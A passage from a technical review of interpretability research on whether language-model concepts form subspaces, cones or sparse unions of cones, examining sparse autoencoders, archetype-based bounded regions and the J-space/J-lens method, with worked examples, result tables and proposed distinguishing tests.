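| | DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 |
| Cosine between matched atoms | Artificial | 0.606 | 0.935 |
| | Pythia-160M | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| | DINOv2 | 0.836 | 0.862 |
| Overlap of active sets | Artificial | 0.113 | 0.487 |
| | Pythia-160M | 0.398 | 0.631 |
| | DINOv2 | 0.519 | 0.524 |

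AbsTopK reduces the error by 29% on artificial data whose weights take both signs, but increases it by 7–8% on the real activations. If most concepts in these models were two-sided axes, we would expect at least some of the gain to carry over. The result is therefore evidence against the strongest version of the signed account, in which nearly every atom is an axis. It is compatible with most concepts having one sign and a minority, such as gender, having two.

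Signed codes were more stable across runs, especially on Pythia-160M. This may be because a nonnegative SAE has to split each axis between two atoms and does so differently in each run. But Nelson and colleagues didn't test artificial data with only nonnegative weights, so we don't know whether AbsTopK would also be more stable on such data.

The retest also reversed one of the main SAEBench results. On Pythia-160M, TopK scored 0.381 on spurious correlation removal and AbsTopK scored 0.330. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the test may favour TopK because a weight of zero clearly means "absent" for a nonnegative atom, but that doesn't explain why Zhu and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies differ in models, dictionary sizes, k and training. Their sparse probing scores also differ widely, at about 0.91 for both designs on Pythia-160M and 0.50–0.66 on the two smallest models of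 Zhu and colleagues. With so many differences, neither study settles whether signed codes work better for language models in general.

### Different runs, different cones

If an SAE had found the model's own cones, we would expect a second SAE trained on the same data to find them too. For TopK on Pythia-160M, the overlap of active sets (the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either) is 0.398. Each run has 40 active atoms, so the two share about 23 and differ in the other 17. The two SAEs therefore assign the same activation to different cones.

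Nelson and colleagues prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary may not fix this. For some dictionaries, every sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that uses different active atoms on some of the data. The classical guarantee of a unique code does not apply to their SAEs either, because with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the Welch bound limits that guarantee to at most 15 active atoms, and they used 40.

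They also tried a stronger SAE, with signed weights, a five-step encoder and a penalty on overlap between atoms that are active together. On the simpler artificial data, its active sets had an overlap of 0.997, so it recovered nearly the same code every time. On Pythia-160M it had the lowest error of any design, at 0.148, but an overlap of 0.375. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low overlap to the difficulty of training it. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations are not sums of a few atoms from any fixed dictionary, in which case there is no correct active set to find.

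### What an atom can respond to

The cones describe the reconstructions the decoder can produce. The encoder determines a different shape, the region of activation space in which an atom is active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives this region by treating g as a projection that replaces the scores with the nearest code the design allows. ReLU allows all nonnegative codes, and TopK allows only those with at most k positive weights.

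In a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder, each atom is active in a half-space, so a single atom can match a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. In a TopK autoencoder, an atom's pre-activation must also be among the k largest, so the atom is active in a region made of many-sided pyramids. Using TopK therefore assumes that concepts differ in angle and, because k is fixed, that they all have the same number of dimensions.

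Both designs would have trouble separating "small", "medium" and "large" if a model encoded them as lengths 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. Any half-space that contains "medium" also contains "small" or "large", and all three have the same angle. A fixed k is also a problem if one concept lies on a line and another fills six dimensions, because any k is too large for the first or too small for the second.

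Hindupur and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data and real activations, and report that the SAEs missed concepts that violated their assumptions. They also built a new SAE, SpaDE, which recovered concepts the others missed. They conclude that different SAEs are not interchangeable, so a concept's absence from one SAE's dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

A group of atoms can pick out concepts that a single atom can't. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and work out when, with ReLU, it matches the set of examples on which every atom in a group is active. One atom is enough if a flat boundary separates the concept from all other examples. A group can pick it out if the concept's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, includes no other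 examples and none come arbitrarily close to it.

This rules out some simple concepts. Suppose again that singular nouns sit at 0 and plural nouns at −1 and 1. Two atoms, one active above −0.5 and the other below 0.5, are both active only for singular nouns. No group of ReLU atoms is jointly active only for plural nouns, because any atom active at both −1 and 1 is also active at 0.

Combining atoms often improved F1 scores in experiments. On artificial data with a concept surrounded by others, the best single ReLU atom scored 0.405, and seven atoms together reached 0.887. Across image and text data, 13 of 15 concepts had their best ReLU score with several atoms. But when Zhang and colleagues included TopK SAEs, 12 of the 15 had their best overall score with a single TopK atom, because competing atoms supply the extra boundaries. Whether a concept appears to need one atom or several therefore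 depends partly on the choice of g.

The encoder can also create structure that the labels lack. In one artificial dataset, the atoms appeared to show a hierarchy among concepts that had none. For each concept, Zhang and colleagues identified the atoms that were active on all its examples, then took the region where all those atoms were active. The regions of inner concepts covered 92–95% of their outer neighbours, while the outer regions covered only 70–73% of the inner concepts. A researcher could easily mistake this asymmetry for a relation between a general concept and a special case.

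Similar problems appeared in language models. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B (2024), using tokens labelled by their first letter. For each letter, they looked for the smallest atom region containing at least 70% of its tokens. That region closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The region for "b", for example, also contained "getBean" and "listBox", so the atom seems to respond to something like "b near the start".

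### Do SAE cones contain human concepts?

Human labels provide a reference that does not depend on the SAE. Rocchi and colleagues compare concept cones learned with and without labels. The cones learned with labels come from concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers that first score human-chosen attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use those scores to choose a class. Each attribute has a vector w_i and a score that is never negative, so Rocchi and colleagues treat the vectors as generators of a cone, as they do with SAE atoms.

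Their containment hypothesis is that a good SAE's cone should contain the human cone, or come close, using only a few atoms per attribute. To test it, they find a nearby sparse nonnegative sum of atoms, p_i, for each w_i and calculate

coverage = Σ‖p_i‖² / Σ‖w_i‖².

Coverage is close to 1 if the SAE's cone contains nearly all of the human vectors. Other metrics measure how well individual atoms match human concepts, in direction and in activity, and how well a linear map predicts the human scores from the SAE's code (R²). The table compares trained TopK SAEs with random, untrained ones.

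| Vision model and images | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | R², trained | R², random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

Rocchi and colleagues attribute the random SAEs' much higher coverage to a lack of structure. Wendel's theorem shows that the cone of 2d random directions in d dimensions is the entire space with probability one half, and with many more directions this is almost certain. Rocchi and colleagues used two atoms per dimension, and language-model SAEs often use many more, so high coverage can just mean that the atoms point in all directions.

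Low coverage is also hard to interpret, because the human vectors are used for reading and the atoms for writing. In the small example from the beginning, (1, −0.75) reads the weight on v1 exactly. The nearest point to it in the cone of v1 and v2 is (1, 0), so its coverage is only 0.64, even though the dictionary contains the right atoms. This may help explain how a trained SAE can have a coverage of 0.01 and still predict the human scores well.

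The choice of SAE strongly affects coverage. For birds with ResNet-50, a ReLU SAE had a coverage of 0.73 and a TopK SAE 0.25, although their R² values were 0.98 and 0.96. Both learned from the same model's activations, so most of the difference in containment comes from the tool. The R² results are better evidence that training finds something real, since trained SAEs beat random ones in every row. But a linear map can use negative weights, so R² doesn't test for cones.

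### Bounded regions instead of cones

A cone has no outer limit, so if v represents "rabbit", 100v does too. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes, based on a study of DINOv2, that concepts are bounded regions. It presents this idea, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, as a working hypothesis.

They started with a nonnegative SAE with 32,000 atoms, eight of them active per image patch. They chose a design in which every atom is a weighted average of real activations, because it is more stable than ordinary SAEs, which learn different atoms in different runs. This SAE explained more than 88% of the variance. Its atoms overlapped more than random ones, some formed opposite pairs that seemed to be ends of one axis, and a few that encoded position were active almost everywhere, so the dictionary did not look like a set of nearly perpendicular, unrelated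 directions.

In their alternative, each group of related concepts has several landmarks, called archetypes. An activation is a sum of one point from each of a few groups,

x = p_1 + p_2 + …, with p_i = Σ z_ij a_ij, z_ij ≥ 0 and Σ z_ij = 1 for each i, summing over j,

where a_ij is the j-th archetype of group i. For example, one point may lie close to "rabbit" among the animals and another close to "brown" among the colours. The requirement that each group's weights sum to 1 is what separates this from a cone. A mixture of half "rabbit" and half "cat" is possible, but twice "rabbit" is not. Bhalla and colleagues describe the same choice as one between concepts as directions, which generate cones, and concepts as points, which generate bounded polytopes.

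The theoretical argument for the hypothesis is based on attention. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from various positions, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, and the layer adds the heads' outputs. The result is a sum of points from convex sets, as the hypothesis requires. This is also true of language models, but it gives the hypothesis only limited support. The vectors being averaged change with the input, so the landmarks are not fixed. The residual stream also contains the outputs of other layers, including feed-forward layers, which do not take averages. In addition, any finite set of activations fits inside some bounded polytope.

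Fel and colleagues offer three observations in support:

- Straight lines between two activations leave the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stay close to it.
- Mixtures of about ten archetypes per image rebuild the patches as well as the SAE does, or better.
- The archetypes' weights show groups that tend to occur together.

The first finding does not favour bounded regions over cones. A sum of convex sets is itself convex, so if activations filled the whole sum, straight lines between them would stay inside it. The finding fits only if each activation uses a few of the groups, in which case a sparse union of cones or a curved surface would explain it equally well. Paths through neighbouring activations also stay close to real activations by construction.

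The second observation shows that the patches of one image occupy few dimensions. Mixtures of ten points lie in an affine subspace of at most nine dimensions, so principal component analysis with nine components would fit at least as well without any bounds. The comparison also gives each image its own archetypes, while the SAE must use one dictionary for all images.

Fel and colleagues did not test language models, and DINOv2 may be a special case. Its training scores each patch as a mixture of about 128,000 learned prototypes, and Fel and colleagues suggest this as one source of the landmarks. The earlier results on language models are mixed. Steering towards animals or countries worked better when the subspace had an offset, which is consistent with regions away from the origin. But in the weekday experiment on Mistral, the angle seemed to determine the day even at twice the normal radius,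 so the experiment showed no sign of a boundary within that range.

Even if the hypothesis is right, activations alone may not be enough to identify the regions. Fel and colleagues point out that different sets of polytopes can have the same sum. A regular hexagon, for instance, is the sum of three line segments and also the sum of two triangles, so the same activations could come from three concepts with two extremes each or two concepts with three extremes each. They suggest attention weights and the outputs of individual heads could help distinguish such cases.

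## J-space: the words a model is ready to say, as a union of cones

A sparse autoencoder learns its atoms from activations, so its cones may be a product of the training method. The J-space's dictionary is instead derived from the effect that activations have on the words a model later produces. Each atom belongs to one vocabulary token, so researchers don't have to label it afterwards. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, defines the J-space as a union of cones and states that it is not a subspace. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with key results repeated on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

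### The Jacobian lens

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers. At the same or a later position t′, the final activation changes by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives:

J = ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The token scores therefore change by about W_U·J·δ, where W_U is the unembedding matrix and we ignore the normalisation just before it.

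The Jacobian varies with the context, because later layers use the same information differently in different texts. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens and all pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t. This gives one matrix J_ℓ per layer. The rows of W_U·J_ℓ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. A small step along the vector for "spider" raises the average score of "spider" more than an equally small step in any other direction.

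For example, suppose activations have two coordinates and the unembedding vector for "spider" is (1, 0). In half of contexts, the later layers add the second coordinate to the first, and in the other half they subtract it. The direction that most increases the logit for "spider" is then (1, 1) in the first half and (1, −1) in the second. Averaging the two directions gives (1, 0), which keeps only the effect common to both.

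Researchers read an activation h by computing softmax(W_U·norm(J_ℓ·h)), where norm is the model's final normalisation, and listing the highest-scoring tokens. Apart from the effect of that normalisation, each token's score is the inner product of h with the token's J-lens vector. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and reads every layer as if it were the last. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two methods on six sets of prompts that required the model to work out a known but unstated concept, and the J-lens found the concept more reliably on all six.

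### Why the span is not enough

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions. In the early layers the J-lens vectors lie close to a small subspace, but about 38% of the way through the model they spread over most of the residual stream. They typically span all of it, in which case every activation is a sum of J-lens vectors with positive or negative weights. We therefore learn nothing about an activation from knowing that it lies in their span.

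Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of points that k J-lens vectors can produce with nonnegative weights, where k is usually 25 or less. They limit k because sums of all the J-lens vectors may fill the space even when the weights are nonnegative. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in J-space, which they approximate with gradient pursuit.

The limit on k restricts the set more than the sign condition does. Each cone has at most 25 dimensions in a space of thousands, so any finite number of cones has zero volume in the full space. Within each 25-dimensional subspace, the sign condition allows only one of about 34 million combinations of signs.

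That condition depends partly on a convention. If we add the same vector to every token's unembedding vector, all the scores at a position change by the same amount, so the model's predictions stay the same. But the J-lens vectors also shift, which changes the cones. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate a quadrant. Subtracting their average gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which generate a line. The model's predictions therefore constrain the differences between J-lens vectors but don't determine which activations count as nonnegative combinations.

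### About 25 active vectors

To estimate how many J-lens vectors are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues add them to the code one at a time. They stop when the next vector improves the reconstruction less than the next vector from an equally large set of random directions would. The count is near zero in the first third of the model and has a median of about 25 in the middle layers. With that many vectors, the code explains at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what the random directions explain.

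Subtracting the random result matters because the best few directions from a huge random set will explain part of any vector by chance. Among 100,000 random directions in 5,000 dimensions, the 25 that best match a given vector would explain about 7% of its squared length. But the control is still lenient, because random directions are spread evenly while real activations vary far more along some directions than others. Any dictionary that favours those directions would explain more than the control. Random vectors with the same covariance as the activations would be a stricter comparison.

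Twenty-five vectors can also represent fewer than 25 concepts, because the vocabulary has separate tokens for "limit", "Limit" and "limits". Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that such redundancy may inflate the count. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by having the model read lists of 80 words. They counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 J-lens tokens in any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at each comma, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few, including animals the model had not read yet. A group of J-lens vectors seems to represent the category as a whole, much as several autoencoder atoms can share one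 manifold.

The J-space allows any 25 tokens to be active together, so it includes many combinations that the model may never use. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a weighted mixture of two countries' input vectors. In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, they mostly lay near the activation for one country or the other. A cone generated by the two countries' vectors contains every mixture, including those in between, where few of these activations lay. Models can represent some pairs of concepts together. When told to think about citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, the model often represented both at the same token, but it rarely did this with a concept and the result of a calculation.

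The code is not unique either. While Sonnet 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, gradient pursuit selected several vectors for the first intermediate result, including "26" and "29" as well as the correct "21". Gurnee and colleagues explain that the pursuit can pick a close but wrong token while a concept is still forming, then find the right one a few layers later.

They also report that J-lens scores have high excess kurtosis in the middle layers, meaning that a few scores are far from the rest. This supports sparsity but not the sign condition, because kurtosis uses fourth powers and so treats large negative scores like large positive ones. Skewness uses third powers and would distinguish them.

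### Swapping one word for another

The main intervention exchanges two concepts inside an activation. To replace "spider" with "ant", Gurnee and colleagues do the following:

1. Take the two J-lens vectors, v_s for "spider" and v_t for "ant".
2. Find the weights c_s and c_t that make c_s·v_s + c_t·v_t as close as possible to the activation h.
3. Exchange the two weights by adding (c_t − c_s)·v_s + (c_s − c_t)·v_t to h.
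4. Do this at every token position in a range of layers, and let the model continue.

The part of h perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. Step 2 uses least squares instead of separate inner products because J-lens vectors are not generally perpendicular to each other.

After the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this one, swapping that step produced the matching answer 54% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap might work because the "spider" vector already contains some "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed the answer.

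A model can also use the same vector to answer several kinds of question. Exchanging the France vector for the China vector changed the answers about a country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of 48 for countries and none of 48 for numbers. The number swaps may have failed because the model does not represent small numbers along the J-lens vectors for their tokens.

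The swap doesn't depend on cones. Step 2 allows negative weights, so the procedure would be the same if each concept were a full line. For example, let the two J-lens vectors be (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let h be (1.4, −0.8, 5). The weights are 2 and −1, and exchanging them gives (0.2, 1.6, 5). Because one weight is negative, the part in the plane of the two vectors lies outside their cone both before and after the swap.

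Gurnee and colleagues also tried a double-strength swap, which subtracts twice as much of the old concept's vector and adds twice as much of the new one's. If the weights start at 2 and 0, this makes them −2 and 4. The J-space excludes negative weights, yet successes rose from 76 to 101. The larger weight on the new concept may account for the whole gain. Keeping that weight fixed while making the old one increasingly negative would show whether negative weights have any effect.

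### Splitting a concept vector

A successful swap shows that J-lens vectors can change an answer, but another vector for the same concept might work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by building concept vectors without the J-lens and splitting each into a J-space part and a remainder.

For the first test, the researchers computed a vector for each concept by recording the activation before the model's reply to "Tell me about" that concept and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. The J-space part of this vector was a nonnegative sum of 16 J-lens vectors and contained a median of only 6–7% of the vector's squared length. The researchers then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they used either the J-space part of the concept vectors or the remainder to swap the item for another.

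The second test used 90 two-hop questions, which require an unstated middle step. Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each middle step from varied prompts that imply it. This time the J-space part used 25 J-lens vectors and contained about 10–15% of the vector's squared length.

| What they swapped | Naming an item: new item among the top five outputs | Two-hop question: new answer ranked first |
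|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the words themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

Clamping holds the concept's J-lens coordinates at their values from an unedited run. This prevents later layers from using the edited remainder to write the new concept back into the J-space.

In the naming test, Gurnee and colleagues rescaled all the edits to the same size. The J-space part has only about a quarter of the concept vector's length, so rescaling enlarged it almost four times as much as the remainder. The 59% and 5% therefore compare the two directions at equal strength, and do not show that the J-space part has such a large effect at its natural strength.

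A purely linear model can produce a similar split, so a small part with a large effect doesn't require a cone. Suppose the average activations for two concepts differ by (4, 1), and the model chooses between their names using only the second coordinate. The J-lens finds the direction (0, 1). The part of the difference along that direction is (0, 1), which has 1/17, or about 6%, of the squared length but all of the effect on the answer.

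The two-hop results are harder to explain this way, because the model never outputs the middle step. The vector for "spider" is derived from effects on the word "spider", yet it also changes the number of legs the model gives. This is good evidence that later layers use J-lens directions for more than choosing the next word, but it doesn't show whether the concept has one sign or two along each direction.

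Clamping also does not prove that everything passes through the J-space. Suppose a later layer adds evidence for "China" from both the J-space part and the remainder. Clamping holds the J-space part at its original value, which may be enough to outweigh a change in the remainder. The remainder could then contribute directly to the answer even though swapping it alone rarely changes the outcome.

### Removing the ten most active vectors

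A broader experiment suppressed many J-lens vectors together. At each token position in a range of layers, Gurnee and colleagues:

1. ranked the J-lens vectors by how strongly they were active;
2. selected the top ten, but spared any token that was among the unedited model's ten most likely outputs;
3. removed the activation's projection onto each of the selected vectors.

The ablation spared the likely outputs so that it would test the model's reasoning instead of just preventing the model from saying the answer. Its strength was varied by changing the range of layers.

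At the highest strength, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 kept most of its performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given text. It did much worse at translation, summaries and recalling facts without answer choices, scoring well below the unedited Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its steps, perhaps because it could read intermediate results from its own text.

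One control removed random directions. This comparison is fair only if both edits change the activation by similar amounts, but removing ten random directions from an activation with thousands of dimensions changes it very little. Gurnee and colleagues matched the size of the edits in some of their other ablation experiments.

The ablation selects vectors for each activation, as a sparse union would suggest, but then removes the whole subspace they span. It takes sign into account when choosing the most active vectors but ignores it when removing them. In the example with h = (1.4, −0.8, 5), the nearest point in the cone is (1.4, 0, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, −0.8, 5). Removing the projections onto both vectors also deletes the part with a negative weight, leaving (0, 0, 5).

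The model's weights also give evidence that these directions are special. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next feed-forward block responds to a vector on its own. In the middle layers, the response to J-lens vectors rose to about ten times the response to random directions. Some of this difference is expected, because the J-lens looks for directions that have large effects on later layers. Gurnee and colleagues also found attention heads that copy J-lens vectors between positions much more faithfully than they copy rotated versions of those vectors. Because rotation preserves the shape of every cone, this result is evidence that the vectors' directions matter, but not that their combinations form cones.

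### Subspaces in the formula

In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues give a formal definition. For J-lens vectors v1 to vn and a limit k, they write

F = ⋃ span{v_i : i in S}, over all sets S of k vectors,

d_F(x) = min ‖x − Π_S·x‖, over the same sets,

where Π_S is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the vectors in S. Their text describes F as a union of cones with nonnegative weights. But a span allows weights of either sign, so the formula describes a union of subspaces.

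The two definitions can give different nearest points. In the small example from the beginning, the formula would make all of x its J-space component, while the definition in words would give only the nearest point in the cone. Gurnee and colleagues list restricting the coefficients to positive values as a possible improvement to the formula, although they use that restriction when they measure the J-space.

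The appendix then defines a distance between two unions, F and G, using a set of activations:

Δ(F, G) = √(average of (d_F(x) − d_G(x))²).

Two unions of cones, F and G, are close if they approximate each activation about equally well. A one-sided version of this comparison counts only the activations that G approximates worse than F does. If the one-sided measure is zero, there is no evidence in these activations that F extends outside G.

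For example, with k = 1, let F consist of the rays through (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let G consist of those through (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose half the activations are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1). F fits them all exactly, while G misses (0, 1) by 0.6, so the distance is √(0.36/2), or about 0.42. G appears to be contained in F on this data because no activation lies at (0.6, 0.8), which belongs to G but not to F.

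A small distance between two methods also does not mean that they agree about which words are active. If the only activation is (1, 1), the ray through (1, 0) and the ray through (0, 1) both miss it by 1. Their errors are equal, so the distance between them is zero, even though one code contains only the first concept and the other only the second.

The same measure could compare a union of cones with the union of subspaces generated by the same vectors, to show how much the sign condition reduces accuracy. In their appendices, Gurnee and colleagues report neither this comparison nor one with a fixed subspace of matched size. The closest controls there dampen activations along atoms from other dictionaries, including sparse autoencoders. J-lens vectors spread over most dimensions, which is evidence against one small subspace containing them all, but a union of subspaces would have the same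 spread.

### Phrases, relations and the choice of k

The J-lens has a vector only for concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection" can appear only as two separate words, and "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues partly address this with a template lens that covers about 12,700 words. For each word w, Claude writes passages that lead up to it without using it, and the researchers average the activations at the end of those passages. The vector for the word is

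t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ_w is the average for that word, μ is the overall average, Σ is the covariance matrix and λ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. This has the same form as the vector that LEACE uses to measure a concept.

The template lens could still find and swap an intermediate concept whose name was several tokens long, while the J-lens did much worse. For instance, swapping the template vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes picks up the final answer too early and misses the intermediate concept. Its vocabulary also has to be fixed in advance, so any J-space depends on the chosen list of words, and a longer list gives a larger union.

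A list of active words also leaves out how they relate. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, the code does not distinguish one spider with eight legs from eight spiders with legs. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that models impose further structure, such as roles or relations, which neither a cone nor a subspace of word vectors would capture.

The researchers also call the choice of k "somewhat arbitrary". They guide it by the estimate of about 25 active vectors, but use both 16 and 25 in their concept-vector experiments. A larger k moves more of any activation into the J-space part and less into the remainder, so "inside" and "outside" are matters of degree. Some readings make no sense to the researchers, and they can't tell whether these come from noise, concepts without a one-token name or content they fail to recognise.

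### What the average Jacobian estimates

It is not obvious why an average of local slopes should describe activations that are far apart. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, answer this with Stein's lemma. They treat the later layers as a function f from an activation h to the average final activation at the current and later positions. If h follows a Gaussian distribution, then

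average of J_f(h) = Cov(f(h), h)·Cov(h)⁻¹.

The right-hand side is the slope of the linear prediction of f(h) from h with the least squared error. So under this assumption, the J-lens is the best single linear approximation of what the later layers do.

For the one-dimensional function f(h) = h³, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3 if h follows a standard normal distribution. If h is instead −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so its slope is 1.

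This justification fits poorly with the J-space, because Gaussian activations would spread symmetrically around their average and have no sparse or one-sided structure for a union of cones to describe. The more the activations resemble a union of cones, the further the J-lens may be from the best linear prediction.

Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, the errors from nonlinearity and from non-Gaussian activations were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the early layers lack concepts that the model could put into words or the J-lens just fails to read them. Because the errors are large in those layers, it is risky to conclude that the concepts are absent.

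Yan and colleagues also measured how strongly each position affects itself and each later one, using the squared size of the Jacobian. A few pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to a nearby one, a pattern they associate with predicting the next token. Others involved particular positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones.

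They then rebuilt the J-lens using only the strongest pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. The average over six tasks was 18.7 with all pairs, 22.1 with the strongest 20%, and 16.5 with the strongest 1%. With the strongest 20%, the count rose from 40.1 to 48.4 for multilingual prompts but fell slightly, from 16.6 to 16.4, for multi-hop questions.

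The J-lens vectors, and therefore the cones, depend on which pairs are averaged. Gurnee and colleagues got fairly consistent results with several other variants of the average. Yan and colleagues describe their work as in progress. Their test counts readings but includes no swaps or ablations, so it doesn't show that the additional readings affect the model's answers. They also don't test the limit on k or the sign of the weights.

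### Work on open models

Anthropic released its code, and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia has fitted J-lenses for dozens of open models. A commentary by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, which appeared alongside the one by Dehaene and colleagues, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

*J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, reports a smaller check on Gemma-3-4B, using a J-lens that Neuronpedia fitted on 616 Wikipedia passages. After the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "Spiders" was the top J-lens token in layers 22 to 24 of 34, and words such as "legs" followed in layer 25. With the logit lens, "spider" became visible only after layer 26. This repeats one of the simplest results on a much smaller model, but with only one prompt and no intervention. It shows that the J-lens can read an unstated concept in this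 model, which would be possible whether the concept formed a line or a ray.

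## Tests that could tell the accounts apart

Most experiments in the five cases only partly tested the shape of a concept, because they had other aims, such as finding a vector that changes an answer. The table compares what each account predicts for five tests.

| Test | Subspace | Single-concept cone | Sparse union of cones | Cases that ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sign of a weight | Real activations have weights of both signs, and both signs have a meaning | Real activations have no negative weights | As for the cone, atom by atom | Refusal (one direction); sparse autoencoders (signed codes) |
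| Sample mixtures of generators | Mixtures with any signs express the concept or one of its values | Every nonnegative mixture expresses the same concept, but some mixtures with negative weights do not | A mixture expresses the concepts of all its atoms | Truth and refusal (nonnegative weights only); days and animals (no cones) |
| Use more atoms than k | No gain once the atoms span the subspace | No gain once the atoms include every generator | The gain over random atoms stops near k, whichever atoms are active | J-space; sparse autoencoders on days and years |
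| Split a vector into the part inside the set and the remainder, at equal length | Only the part inside works | Only the part inside works | Only the part inside works | J-space |
| Transfer to new data | New examples need no new directions | New examples are nonnegative mixtures of the old generators | New examples combine old atoms in new active sets | Gender and number; days and animals |

All three accounts predict the same result for the equal-length split. The much larger effect of the J-space part in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is therefore evidence that the J-lens vectors matter to the model's computation, but not that they form cones.

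A more informative test would compare two parts of the same vector, its nearest point in the cone of the chosen atoms and its projection onto their span. In the small example, where x = 2·v1 − v2 = (1.4, −0.8), the nearest point in the cone is (1.4, 0) and the projection is x itself. They differ by (0, −0.8), and only because one weight is negative. If adding that difference to an activation shifts the output in a way that fits the concepts, the cone has left out something the model uses.

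None of the mixture tests compared nonnegative mixtures with mixtures of the same generators that include negative weights. That comparison would test the cone's boundary.

The results of reversing a sign are hard to interpret because the accounts describe the activations that a model produces without intervention. A cone account does not predict the effect of making a weight negative. The text may become incoherent, or an unrelated concept may appear, as in the example h = f1 − f2. A sign test therefore has to measure which weights occur naturally as well as what an edit does.

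### Why a good fit cannot decide

A fixed 25-dimensional subspace and a J-space with k = 25 both describe an activation with 25 weights, but the J-space code must also record which 25 atoms it uses. With a dictionary of 50,000 atoms, this takes

log2(50,000! / (25! × 49,975!)) ≈ 25·log2(50,000) − log2(25!) ≈ 390.24 − 83.68 = 306.56,

or about 307 bits per activation, before any weight is stored.

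This freedom improves the fit even when the data have no structure. For a random vector in 5,000 dimensions, a fixed 25-dimensional subspace explains 0.5% of the squared length on average, while the best 25 of 50,000 random atoms explain about 6%.

Recording signs also takes bits, one per active atom. Doubling the number of atoms would add almost exactly as many, and Nelson and colleagues note that allowing negative weights effectively doubles a dictionary's capacity. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for nonnegative dictionaries, which need two atoms for every two-sided axis.

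The next table shows four codes with nearly equal description lengths, assuming 7 bits for the size of a weight and 1 bit for its sign.

| Code | Active vectors | Bits for the choice | Bits for signs | Bits for sizes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed subspace | 60 of 60 | 0 | 60 | 420 | 480 |
| Fixed cone | 68 of 68 | 0 | 0 | 476 | 476 |
| Sparse union of subspaces | 25 of 25,000 | 282 | 25 | 175 | 482 |
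| Sparse union of cones | 25 of 50,000 | 307 | 0 | 175 | 482 |

A fair rival to 25 atoms from a dictionary of 50,000 is therefore 60 principal components, not 25.

Comparing signed and nonnegative codes at equal description length still doesn't settle whether coefficients should be signed. A perfectly trained nonnegative code can never fit worse in that comparison, because its 50,000 atoms can be the signed code's 25,000 atoms and their negatives. If the two codes instead have the same number of atoms, the signed code can never fit worse. The fragmentation that Zhu and colleagues object to in nonnegative codes therefore takes up dictionary space rather than reducing accuracy.

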